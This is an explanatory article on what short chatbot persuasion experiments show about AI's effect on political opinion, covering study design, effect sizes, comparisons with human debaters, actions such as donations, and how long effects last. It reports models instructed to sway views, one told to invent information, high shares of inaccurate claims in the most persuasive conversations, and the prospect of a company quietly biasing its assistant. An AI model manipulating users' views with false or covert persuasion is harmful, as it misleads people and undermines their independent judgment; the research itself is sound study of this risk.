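# What short chatbot persuasion experiments can and cannot tell us about effects on society

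## What does a short chatbot experiment measure?

In a chatbot persuasion experiment, researchers instruct a large language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) to change people's minds on an issue through a text conversation. Most conversations last a few minutes and take place inside an online questionnaire, and participants state their opinion again at the end. Social scientists call this a survey experiment, meaning that researchers recruit people, who are usually paid, and randomly assign them to different treatments within a questionnaire. Many people now cite the results as evidence that AI could sway elections or reshape public opinion, but how far the results support that depends on what the experiments measure and what they leave out.

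### One study, step by step

The first study in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, shows the usual procedure. Participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned each participant a conversation partner. Some talked with an AI system that argued for the statement, some talked with a human persuader, and a comparison group talked with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic. The persuasive conversations ran for a median of six exchanges and 14 minutes. Afterwards everyone rated the statement again, and the researchers compared the average final rating in each persuasion group with that in the comparison group.

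Procedures and measures vary between studies. In the studies behind *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), participants passed a short writing test, read a consent form that mentioned a possible conversation with an AI model, and explained their opinion in writing before the treatment. For *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Chen, Kalla and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a company that supplies paid survey-takers, and had their comparison group watch an unrelated video instead of chatting. A review of the field, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), describes agreement scales, ratings of policy support and simulated votes, all of which track changes in opinion. OpenAI's risk assessment of its o1 model relied mainly on raters' impressions of how persuasive a message was. Chen and colleagues criticise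 this approach because perceived and actual effectiveness are rarely correlated.

Random assignment lets researchers attribute a difference between groups to the persuasion. Suppose they toss a coin to assign each of 2,000 participants, 400 of them strong partisans, to a persuasive or a neutral chat. Each group will get about 200 partisans, and age, mood and unmeasured traits will be roughly balanced too. Both groups start with an average agreement of 45. After the chats, the persuasion group averages 55 and the neutral group 46. The estimated effect is 9 points rather than 10, because the neutral group also rose by a point without hearing an argument, perhaps from answering the same question twice. The neutral group is called an active control because its members do something similar, here typing to a chatbot for 15 minutes, without the persuasion.

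An active control cancels only the influences that both groups share. Participants may also try to give researchers the answer they seem to want, which Iyengar (2009), in *Laboratory Experiments in Political Science*, calls experimental demand. A neutral chat doesn't hint at a preferred answer, so the control group doesn't share this influence. Researchers usually guard against demand with a cover story and an unobtrusive measure of the outcome, but both are difficult when a chatbot argues openly for one side and participants answer the same question again a minute later. Demand probably doesn't explain the whole effect, since Chen and colleagues could still detect one five weeks later.

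### Points, people and standard deviations

The 9 points in the example are points on an attitude scale. Researchers also use "percentage point" to mean one person in a hundred changing sides, and the two measures can give very different results. If every participant moves 9 points, from 30 to 39, nobody crosses the midpoint, but if they all move from 45 to 54, the whole group switches sides.

To compare scales of different lengths, researchers divide an effect by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely answers spread around their average. With an SD of 30, a 9-point effect is 0.30 SD. On an issue where people differ less and the SD is 20, the same 9-point effect is 0.45 SD.

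One recent result can be stated in all three units. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some participants a single openly persuasive chat about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The chat moved opinion by 0.36 SD, or 0.49 points on a five-point scale. When the researchers reduced one of the questions to support or no support, the shift was 21 people in a hundred. Someone who sees only the last figure will probably imagine a larger change in opinion than someone who sees only the 0.49 points.

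The average effect also depends on how many people use the chatbot. Suppose researchers offer 1,000 people a political chatbot, 600 use it, and those 600 move by 5 points. The average effect of the offer across all 1,000 is 3 points, which is called the intent-to-treat effect. Dividing it by the share who used the chatbot (3 / 0.6) gives the 5-point effect on users, called the complier average causal effect. This calculation assumes that the offer didn't affect the 400 who ignored it and that nobody in the control group used the chatbot. In a survey experiment, nearly everyone assigned to a conversation has it, so the two figures are almost equal. In ordinary life, many people may never use the chatbot, so the figures differ, and claims about a whole population should use the smaller one.

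None of this shows whether the 9 points would hold elsewhere, which is a question of external validity. Following a standard textbook, Barabas and Jerit (2010), in *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?*, define external validity as how far a causal relationship holds across different people, settings, treatments and outcomes. Druckman (2022), in *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion*, divides settings further, for instance by whether rival speakers compete for the same listener and how long researchers wait before measuring the effect.

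How well a sample's result applies to other people depends largely on how much the effect varies from person to person, as Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018) argue in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*. If the chat moves everybody by 9 points, a sample of paid survey-takers is as good as any other. If it moves people with little interest in politics by 12 points and keen followers by 3, the average effect will be 9 points in a sample with twice as many uninterested people as keen followers, but 7.5 in a country split evenly between the two. Recruiting ten times as many participants from the same pool would make the estimate of 9 more precise but would not bring it closer to 7.5.

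### From a conversation to a society

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on X that he expected AI to become capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, and that this might lead to very strange outcomes. A survey experiment can directly test the first part of his remark, which is about ability in a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues ran such a test, and their AI persuaders beat 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. This kind of experiment can't directly test whether strange outcomes will follow, or whether the harms that others warn about will occur. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, counts influence and manipulation among the risks of malicious use. Chen and colleagues list similar warnings from scholars, governments and industry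 about manipulated public opinion, deeper polarization and mass propaganda.

Between a shift in a questionnaire and any of these outcomes lie at least five further facts:

- how many people use a chatbot that somebody has set up to persuade them (reach);
- whether they would discuss the issue with it, at length, without being paid (willingness to engage);
- whether the change lasts until it matters, for example until election day (persistence);
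- whether a second or a tenth conversation adds to the first (accumulation);
- what the conversation displaces, such as an advertisement, an article or a talk with a friend that might have moved the person anyway.

These facts matter more for some claims than for others. A campaign that hopes to win an election with chatbots needs persuadable voters to talk to them and the effect to last until those people vote, and it gains less if the rival campaign does the same. Reach is less of an obstacle for a company that might quietly bias its own assistant, since hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, as Hackenburg and colleagues note. The effect would depend more on how often the subject comes up and whether many slight nudges add up. For propaganda, it matters most whether AI text adds to the output of hired writers or replaces it. If it only replaces their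 work, the propagandist saves money and the public reads much the same material as before.

Polarization needs a different measurement. Velez and colleagues had their chatbot argue against each person's existing view, which would bring opponents closer together if it worked on everyone. A chatbot that polarized people would have to make each side's views more extreme, and researchers would want to ask people how they feel about the other side as well as what they think about policy.

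John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), a standard account in political science of how messages change minds, separates receiving a message from accepting it. If 10% of voters receive an argument and 20% of those accept it, 2% of voters change their minds. Zaller argued that politically attentive people receive more messages but are better at spotting and resisting those that clash with their outlook, while inattentive people would accept more messages but seldom hear them.

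A survey experiment pays people to receive a message, since they must get through the chat to complete the study. If one in ten people would ordinarily receive a political argument, nearly all ten do in the experiment. The extra nine include many inattentive people, who are among the easiest to persuade if Zaller is right. Chen and colleagues, who applied the distinction between receiving a message and accepting it to chatbots, observe that most earlier research on AI persuasion had measured only acceptance, although campaigns spend heavily just to get voters' attention.

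A survey experiment could also underestimate persuasion, because participants talk to an unfamiliar chatbot only once. Velez and colleagues point out that people may trust an assistant they already use, and that it can draw on earlier conversations with them and return to a subject over weeks. Forced exposure inflates the estimate and the single session may lower it, but a survey experiment alone can't show which distortion is larger.

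### The same gap before AI

Communication researchers ran into this problem in the 1950s. Laboratory experiments regularly changed a good share of participants' opinions, while surveys of the public suggested that broadcasts, newspapers and campaigns changed few. Carl Hovland, a Yale psychologist known for his persuasion experiments, argued in 1959 that the experiments and surveys covered different situations. Participants in an experiment are all exposed to the message, whereas people outside the laboratory mostly encounter messages they already agree with. Experimenters also tend to measure opinions soon after the message and to choose issues on which few people hold deep convictions.

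Iyengar draws on Hovland to warn of weaknesses in both surveys and experiments. Surveys rely on people's own reports of what they saw, which are unreliable. In one set of advertising experiments, more than half of the participants who had watched a political advertisement could not recall it about thirty minutes later. These errors make real effects look smaller. Experimenters control what participants see, but this makes their results harder to generalize to settings where people normally choose what they see, as they do with political news.

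Half a century later, Barabas and Jerit measured the gap. In March 2007 they showed some survey respondents a short passage saying that the fund for Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, would run out in 2018, and the fund for Social Security, the pension programme, in 2040. On April 23 the programmes' trustees announced nearly the same facts, and 54 news stories covered the announcement. The researchers then questioned people who had not seen the passage, and compared those likely to have seen the news with those who were not. For respondents surveyed by the firm Polimetrix, they could check whether a person's main news source had carried the facts, but for those surveyed by a second firm, Knowledge Networks, they had to use a college degree as a stand-in for exposure. They repeated the study in autumn 2008, when the government introduced a new citizenship test.

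| Effect, in people per hundred | Survey experiment | Real news, exposed people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge: Medicare (Polimetrix) | 15 | 13 |
| Knowledge: Medicare (Knowledge Networks) | 22 | 9 |
| Knowledge: citizenship test | 15 | 11 |
| Beliefs: Medicare (Polimetrix) | 11 | 8 |
| Beliefs: Medicare (Knowledge Networks) | 4 | −6 |
| Beliefs: citizenship test | 6 | 2 |

Hardly anything changed among the public as a whole. In the Polimetrix sample, 47 percent knew before the announcement which programme would run short first, and 45 percent knew afterwards. People who had probably come across the news learned the facts, though somewhat less than participants in the survey experiments did. There is no good evidence that they revised their beliefs.

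This evidence is only suggestive, because one of the exposed groups had just 53 members and nobody assigned exposure at random. If the news had changed beliefs as much as the survey passage did, each of the three comparisons would have had only a 38 to 54 percent chance of detecting the effect. Barabas and Jerit put the chance of all three missing it at 17 percent.

A later study, *Comparing Contemporaneous Laboratory and Field Experiments on Media Effects* (Jerit, Barabas and Clifford, 2013), used random assignment in both a laboratory experiment and a field experiment, which takes place in people's ordinary surroundings. It drew 12,000 registered voters from around Tallahassee, Florida, and assigned half to each. In the field experiment, 3,000 households received a free Sunday newspaper for a month and 3,000 did not, and 1,135 people returned a mailed questionnaire. In the laboratory experiment,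 417 people came to a campus for $30, and the treated half read four stories from the same newspapers before answering the same questions.

On six of the 17 outcomes, the stories had a statistically significant effect in the laboratory but not in the field. The reverse was true for one outcome. All four stories covered Florida's governor unfavourably. In the laboratory, 32 percent of the control group approved of the governor, compared with 23 percent of those who had read the stories. In the field, the figures were 26 and 27 percent. Averaged over all outcomes, laboratory effects were about 3 percentage points larger than field effects.

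Some of that difference could be noise, because Jerit and colleagues averaged the absolute size of the effects, and chance inflates absolute effects more in a smaller sample. But the gap was about zero on topics that none of the stories mentioned, and it widened by nearly 2 points with each story relevant to the question. A harder problem is that the treatments differed. Laboratory participants were shown four stories, while households in the field got a whole newspaper they could leave unread. Whether people choose to read matters for a claim about society, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from people not reading and how much from the setting.

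In a chatbot experiment, the whole conversation concerns the question that follows it, and this is the kind of case where laboratory and field results differed most. The gap may be a different size for chatbots because, unlike newspapers, they can answer a reader's objections. Delay also seems to have contributed to the gap. Among field participants who returned their questionnaires early, three of the four significant differences between laboratory and field disappeared, although these participants chose when to reply.

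## How far does one conversation move people's views?

Talking with a persuasive chatbot for about ten minutes raises people's average agreement with a policy statement by roughly 10 points on a 100-point scale, measured immediately afterward. Opinions of presidential candidates move less, by 2 or 3 points in one US test. Both effects shrink over the following weeks and months, and neither figure by itself shows that anyone would vote or act differently.

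### Policy questions

The largest set of results comes from the three survey experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which ran from December 2024 to May 2025. The participants were 42,357 British adults from Prolific's pool, many of whom joined more than one experiment, for a total of 76,977 participations. They talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political statements, for nine minutes and seven exchanges on average. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

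The conversations moved people by 9.4 points on average. People who had disagreed with the statement beforehand moved by 15.2 points. To estimate the upper end of the range, the researchers used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations with the most promising combination of language model, instructions, training and personal data. These moved people by 15.9 points on average, and initial opponents by 26.1. A campaign that tuned its chatbot carefully might get closer to these figures than to the overall averages, if voters talked to it for as long as the paid participants did.

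Larger models were more persuasive, but size mattered less than post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned to predict text. An August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people by 8.6 points and a March 2025 version by 11.8, though the two are about the same size and differ in their post-training. Grok-3, which is probably much larger than either, moved people by 9.1 points. Across all the models, the researchers estimate that ten times as much computing power in the initial training adds 1.6 points.

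Some participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. GPT-4o's message moved them by 6.1 points and GPT-4.5's by 6.9. Conversations with the same models moved people 2.9 and 3.6 points more. A short text that people read to the end therefore produces about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. The relevant figure for what chatbots add to a well-written leaflet is nearer 3 points than 10.

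### Candidates and conspiracy theories

In *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tried a harder subject, the 2024 US presidential election. Over 2,000 Americans talked with a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. According to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), the researchers told all participants that they were talking with an AI and chose its side at random. One referee, whose report *Nature* published with the study, describes shifts of 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. Another 500 people discussed a less partisan issue, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

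The referees' reports cover only these two votes, and one referee objected to the focus on the US. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that the published study also includes experiments during elections in Canada and Poland, where the chatbots again changed opinions. This partly answers the objection.

People's views of candidates are probably harder to change than their views of policies because they already know so much about the candidates. Another referee pointed out that presidential nominees are among the best-known figures in politics, and that Trump inspires especially strong opinions. By contrast, few of the British participants can have had firm views on all 707 statements they might have been given. An estimate of what chatbots could do in a US presidential election should start from the 2 or 3 points.

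Chatbots can also change people's beliefs about facts. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published experiments in which a chatbot argued against conspiracy theories that participants believed. *Just the Facts* (2026) pools two of them with a newer experiment, for a total of 2,594 participants, including 897 in control groups. Velez and colleagues cite a wider review, the AI Trials Observatory by Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg (November 2026), which found an average reduction in conspiracy beliefs of 0.45 SD across nine trials. Velez and colleagues' own single chat about basic income had a similar effect, 0.36 SD. The Observatory's figure is not an average for political persuasion in general, because all nine trials concerned conspiracy theories. Chatbots can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories, as Costello and colleagues (2026) found in *Large language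 models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*.

### AI against human persuaders

Whether 10 points is a lot depends partly on how far a person could move someone's views in the same chat. Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) describes an analysis of seven early studies, from 2023 to 2025, in which AI was about as persuasive as humans on average, though results varied widely between studies.

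Hackenburg and colleagues ran a tougher comparison of AI and human persuaders between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. They used newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and didn't tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. They recruited skilled amateur persuaders by inviting roughly the top tenth of 1,154 contestants in a four-round tournament. They let the debaters choose the policy statements and offered prizes of up to £1,000 to all the human persuaders except the random laypeople.

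| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect compared with a neutral chat, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 |
| 87 tournament winners | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |

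In the experiments with laypeople and debaters, the AI systems moved people's views by an average of 13.9 points. The best individual human, one of the coached debaters, moved them by an estimated 9.9 points. The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but their improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

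The format favored the AI in some respects. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, whereas a real campaign worker could paste in prepared answers. They also stopped human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. The results show that, in text conversations between strangers, a campaign would now lose little persuasiveness by replacing skilled staff with AI, and would probably gain some. Because all the persuaders were strangers to the people they talked with, the results don't show that a chatbot would be more persuasive than a friend or a family doctor.

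### Why some conversations persuade more

The best predictor of a conversation's effect is the number of checkable factual claims the persuader makes. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* randomly assigned models one of eight sets of instructions. Instructions to provide facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques with a good reputation among campaigners and psychologists did worse than the simple instruction: deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views, and moral reframing, which ties the argument to that person's values.

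Software counted 466,769 claims in the conversations, and professional fact-checkers verified a sample of the counts. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made over 25 claims per conversation when told to use information, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Lin and colleagues barred their chatbots from using facts and evidence, which cut the persuasive effect by more than half, PsyPost reports.

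Instructions to use more facts may also change other things about a conversation, so Hackenburg and colleagues limited some of the AI systems to roughly the length and speed of elite debaters' replies. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds over each, while the AI without limits wrote 294 words in under a second. With the limits, the number of claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the AI's effect fell by 4.2 points, to the same level as that of the coached debaters.

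This is good evidence that the AI's advantage comes from how much it can write, but weaker evidence that the claims themselves persuade people, because the restriction changed length, speed and the number of claims together. The number of claims did predict persuasion better than the number of words when the researchers included both in the same analysis. But coaching raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54 percent, which implies a total of only four or five. The slowed AI made well over twice as many and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Either something besides the number of claims helped the debaters, or extra claims matter less after the first few.

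The claims also don't have to be true. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg and colleagues, compared 13 groups of conversations and found that the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75 percent. Participants were poor at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt that their partner had lied. But falsehood doesn't seem to help a persuader either. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more false claims and was no more persuasive. In the 500 most promising conversations, 30 percent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average, probably because a model that has to keep producing facts runs short of true ones.

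AI's authority doesn't seem to explain the effect. AIhub describes an experiment in which a chatbot's arguments reduced belief in conspiracy theories even when people thought they were talking with a human expert.

Personal data made little difference. The researchers gave some models a participant's starting opinion and written reasons, and in some experiments also their age, gender, education, party and other details. Personalization added 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method of personalization added more than 1 point. These experiments therefore give little support to the fear that AI will find the perfect argument for each voter. However, no participant had a long history with the chatbot, and months of conversation with an assistant would reveal much more about a person than a questionnaire does.

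### Opinions and actions

A referee for Lin and colleagues wanted to see whether participants would act as well as state their views. Later experiments found that AI can move people to act, though not always by changing their opinions.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) studied real petitions and donations in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. Among 14,779 UK adults, a conversation of about ten minutes raised the share who signed a petition on the issue from about 21 to 40 percent, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers*. Effects on opinions and actions were uncorrelated, and conversations dense with information were less effective at getting people to act.

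This makes sense if the two effects occur in different people. Someone who already supports a cause may need only a reason to sign, and their opinion hardly changes. Someone who opposed it may move from 20 to 40 on the scale and still not want to sign. A campaign that wants to raise turnout among its supporters would need to know about the first kind of person, but would learn very little about them from an attitude scale.

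Hackenburg and colleagues therefore changed their instructions for a contest over charitable giving, telling Claude Opus 4.6 to explain what a donation to Save the Children would concretely achieve. It competed against 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity over seven years. After a conversation of about ten minutes, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had a neutral chat, those who talked with a canvasser gave 7 pence more on average, and those who talked with the AI gave 21 pence more. Most of the AI's lead over the canvassers came from larger gifts, although it also persuaded 6 more people in a hundred to give something.

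The money was real, but it was a small bonus that the researchers had just given participants. Giving up part of it is a much smaller commitment than setting up a monthly donation. Neither experiment measured whether or how people voted.

### How much a changed answer means

Participants can easily tell that a persuasive chat is meant to change their views, and some may report the change they think the researchers want, which could inflate all these figures. In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, people who talked with the openly persuasive chatbot rated it 1.55 SD higher on "trying to persuade" than people who discussed autumn with a chatbot rated theirs.

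Comparing different persuaders helps to show how much of the measured change comes from participants wanting to please. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, humans and AI argued just as openly for the same statements on the same website, so a participant who only wanted to please had much the same reason to do so with either. Yet the AI moved people 8 points further than random laypeople did, and it lost part of its effect when the researchers slowed it down. Politeness could explain this pattern only if people became more polite as they heard more claims.

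Even with this comparison, politeness could account for some or all of the 4.7 points that laypeople achieved, and for a similar part of the AI's effect. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that some of the AI's effect was still detectable five to ten months later, when few people would still be trying to please a researcher. This is persuasive evidence that some of the effect was sincere, but the later effect was much smaller, so it can't show that the whole immediate effect was. The wish to please researchers probably adds something to the immediate figures, but we can't tell from these experiments how much.

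Careless answers are less of a worry. People who click at random do so in both groups, which usually makes a real effect look smaller. The researchers also removed participants who failed an engagement check. Dropouts could cause more trouble because people who stay to the end of a chat may be more open to AI, as one of the *Nature* referees noted. But in the experiments with 19 models, at most 3.5 percent of participants left after the researchers assigned them to a group. Even if everyone who left would have answered 0 and everyone else answered 100, their absence could change a group's average by only 3.5 points.

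A bigger problem is that these studies leave out people who never sign up for them. The same referees worried that someone who chooses to spend several minutes chatting for a survey may be unusually open to new arguments, and that a real campaign would meet more distraction and cynicism. Reweighting the sample in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* to match the British population by age, sex and education hardly changed the results, but a 60-year-old who joins Prolific may still be more open to new arguments than other 60-year-olds. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over humans held in 45 of 49 subgroups, but they accept that people who wouldn't opt in may respond differently.

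Velez and colleagues tested a single persuasive chat about basic income on two different samples, which gives a rough check on whether results from Prolific hold for other groups. On Prolific, DeepSeek V3.2 moved opinion by 0.56 SD and Claude Sonnet 5 by 0.82 SD. Among registered voters recruited by email, the effect was the 0.36 SD already mentioned. These voters were not typical, because they had volunteered to use a chatbot for months. They also answered a question about basic income every week, which may have settled their opinions. Even so, the gap suggests that results from Prolific could be too high by a third or more for other groups.

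Effects also depend on how wary people are. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, warned some participants about AI persuasion beforehand, which reduced its effect by 48 percent across their experiments. Some of this reduction could be a demand effect, since participants can infer from a warning that the researchers hope to see resistance. But if public awareness works at all like the warnings, a first encounter with a persuasive chatbot may have a larger effect than later ones.

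A measurable shift on a scale may not change which side anyone is on. A referee of Lin and colleagues' paper gave the example of a voter who moves from 100 to 98, which makes no difference to the vote, and asked how many participants had crossed the midpoint. The average shift doesn't show this, since 2.5 points could come from everyone moving slightly or from 5 people in a hundred moving by 50 points.

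Among participants who initially opposed a policy statement, 48 percent of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with between 24 and 34 percent for the different groups of human persuaders. Some would have crossed the midpoint anyway, because people near the middle often give slightly different answers the second time they are asked, so the safer figure is the difference between AI and human persuaders, 16.5 percentage points. These were British policy questions that participants may seldom have thought about. There is no reason to expect a similar rate of switching between Trump and Harris, where the average shift was much smaller.

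## How long do the effects last?

Most of the change a single chatbot conversation makes to political attitudes fades within a year. On policy questions, about 40 percent of the effect remains after one month and about 14 percent after ten. Warmer feelings towards the other party mostly fade within a week. Conspiracy beliefs are the main exception. In the best-known experiment, they were still lower two months after the conversation.

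These percentages measure retention, the share of the immediate effect that remains when researchers ask participants the same questions again after a delay. If a conversation moves people by 10 points relative to a control group, and the two groups still differ by 4 points a month later, retention is 40 percent.

### The follow-ups so far

Hackenburg and colleagues waited the longest to follow up. In September 2026 they invited everyone from their contests between AI and human persuaders to another survey. Participants rated the same policy statements again, five to ten months after the conversations. Those from the fundraising contest received a new £1 bonus and decided how much to give to Save the Children. The follow-up in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* came after one month and covered conversations with GPT-4o. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues questioned their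 US participants again more than a month after the chat about Trump or Harris, according to the supplement to *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*.

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), participants explained their evidence for a conspiracy theory before a chatbot argued against it. The researchers asked them about the belief again after ten days and after two months.

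Two experiments on polarization included a follow-up. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026), Democrats talked for five minutes with a chatbot that played a typical Republican, and rated how warmly they felt towards Republicans. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) set the chatbot's party and its opinion separately, so that some participants talked with a chatbot that supported the other party but agreed with them. One of its measures was affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other.

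Other researchers have looked beyond party politics. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) tested whether dialogues with an AI could make people readier to accept that they might be wrong, and *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) tested whether a chatbot could shift people's moral judgments.

| Study and outcome | Delay | Share who returned | Immediate effect | Later effect | Retention |
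| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lira Luttges and colleagues: warmth towards Republicans | 1 week | 84% | 9.8 points | 1.0 (not significant) | 11% |
| *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* | 2 weeks | – | 0.19 on its own scale | 0.19 | About 100% |
| *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* | 2 weeks | – | 0.11 on its own index | 0.13 | About 120% |
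| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*: policy attitudes | 1 month | – | About 9 points | 3 to 4 | 36–42% |
| Kim and colleagues: affective polarization | At least 4 weeks | 82% | 5.3 points | Not detectable | – |
| Lin and colleagues: Trump or Harris | Over 1 month | 84% | 2 to 3 points | About 0.8 | 25–34% |
| Costello and colleagues: conspiracy beliefs | 2 months | 86% | 16.8 points | No significant change | 76–100% |
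| Hackenburg and colleagues: donations, AI's lead over canvassers | 4.5 months | – | 15 pence | 1 penny (not significant) | – |
| Hackenburg and colleagues: policy attitudes, AI | Median 10 months | 69% | 12.9 points | 1.9 | 14% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues: policy attitudes, human persuaders | Median 10 months | 69% | 7.3 points | 0.4 (not significant) | 5% |

The delay explains surprisingly little of the variation. The effect on warmth towards the other party had almost vanished after a week, while the effect on conspiracy beliefs had barely shrunk after two months. Kim and colleagues found a similar contrast within one experiment. After a month, feelings towards the parties had returned to their earlier level. But people who had talked to a chatbot from their own party that disagreed with them still thought their party's supporters were further from them on the issue, and this effect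 had shrunk only from 5.4 to 3.9 points. Perhaps they had learned something about their party and remembered it.

The two-week results that showed no decay are weaker evidence of lasting effects than they seem. For intellectual humility, the margin of error around the change between the two measurements is about half the size of the effect, so the true effect could have halved. The moral judgments study had only about 50 participants, and the apparent growth in its effect is probably due to chance. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) reports that a chatbot that argued from moral rules and duties had lost part of its effect after two weeks. One that argued from the best overall consequences showed no significant loss, but this group had just 64 people. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports a larger experiment, with 1,968 participants. Conversations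 with GPT-4 made them less confident in their political views, and the effect lasted up to 21 days.

The lack of a lasting effect may not matter much when a donor gives money at the end of the conversation, although a fundraiser who wants monthly donations needs the donor to stay persuaded. A campaign that talks to a voter who already has a postal ballot needs the effect to last only until the voter fills it in.

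### How researchers estimate decay

The simplest method is to compare the randomly assigned groups again at the follow-up, as Hackenburg and colleagues did. This keeps the benefit of random assignment, but it needs many participants because the effect has shrunk and some people have dropped out, while opinions vary as much as before. In Lin and colleagues' simulations, the difference between groups was statistically significant in 83 percent of cases immediately but in only 41 percent at follow-up, even though part of the effect always remained.

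Lin and colleagues therefore planned a different calculation. They took each participant's change in opinion right after the chat and from the start to the follow-up, and estimated how far the first change predicted the second. The coefficient is 1 if people keep all of their initial change and 0 if they lose all of it. For candidate preference it was 0.34, which they interpret as 34 percent retention. In the simulations, this method detected the surviving effect 85 percent of the time.

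However, the calculation also picks up changes that the chatbot didn't cause. Suppose the chat has no effect on anyone, and each answer is a person's settled opinion plus a small random error. The first two answers are then equally good guides to that opinion, so a formula that predicts the third answer from them will give them about equal weight. The calculated "retention" will be near 50 percent, even though there was no effect to retain. The simulations can't reveal this problem because in them every change between the first two answers is an effect of the conversation.

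Comparing the randomly assigned groups gave an estimate of 26 percent for candidate preference, which is close to the other estimate but not statistically distinguishable from zero. A quarter to a third is therefore a reasonable best guess, but the narrow margin of error around the 0.34 greatly understates the uncertainty.

The results for voting intentions show how noisy such comparisons are. Immediately after the chats, the share of people who said they would vote for Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher among those who had talked with the pro-Harris chatbot than among those who had talked with the pro-Trump one. The share who said they would vote for Trump was 2.2 points higher among those who had talked with the pro-Trump chatbot. At the follow-up, the difference for Harris was 3.0 points and the difference for Trump was zero. Each follow-up figure has a margin of error of about 2.5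 points, so the apparent difference in how long the two effects lasted could easily be chance.

### Dropouts, choices of analysis and events

People who answer a second survey may differ from those who don't. Suppose a chat moves 1,000 people by 10 points, 700 of them return, and the effect among those 700 is still 5 points. Half of the effect seems to remain. But if the other 300 have lost the whole effect, the average across all 1,000 is 3.5 points, and only 35 percent of the effect remains.

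Costello and colleagues made this pessimistic assumption about the 14 percent who didn't return, and still found an effect of 12.7 points. When Lin and colleagues made it about their missing 16 percent, retention fell from 34 to 25 percent. About 31 percent of participants were missing from the ten-month follow-up, and the same assumption would reduce the AI's remaining effect from 1.9 to about 1.3 points.

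Dropouts distort the results more if different kinds of people leave each group. Hackenburg and colleagues found similar return rates after conversations with AI and with humans, and both polarization studies found no significant difference in dropout between their groups. This is reassuring, but the kinds of people who dropped out could still differ between groups even when the rates are similar.

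Researchers can also influence the result through their choice of analysis, so many preregister it by publishing their plan before collecting the data. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't preregister their follow-up, but they reused the statistical models they had preregistered for the original experiments, which left them less room to pick a favorable analysis. Still, the 95 percent confidence interval for the AI's remaining effect runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points. Because the lower end is so close to zero, the finding that any effect survived is much less secure than the finding that most of it disappeared.

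Whether Lira Luttges and colleagues' study found a significant effect after one week depends on the analysis. In their preregistered comparison of average warmth, 1 point of the effect remained, which was not significant. But many Democrats had rated Republicans at or near the bottom of the scale, which makes a comparison of averages less reliable. When the researchers instead ranked participants from coldest to warmest, 21 percent of the effect remained, which was significant. In both analyses, about four-fifths or more of the effect had disappeared.

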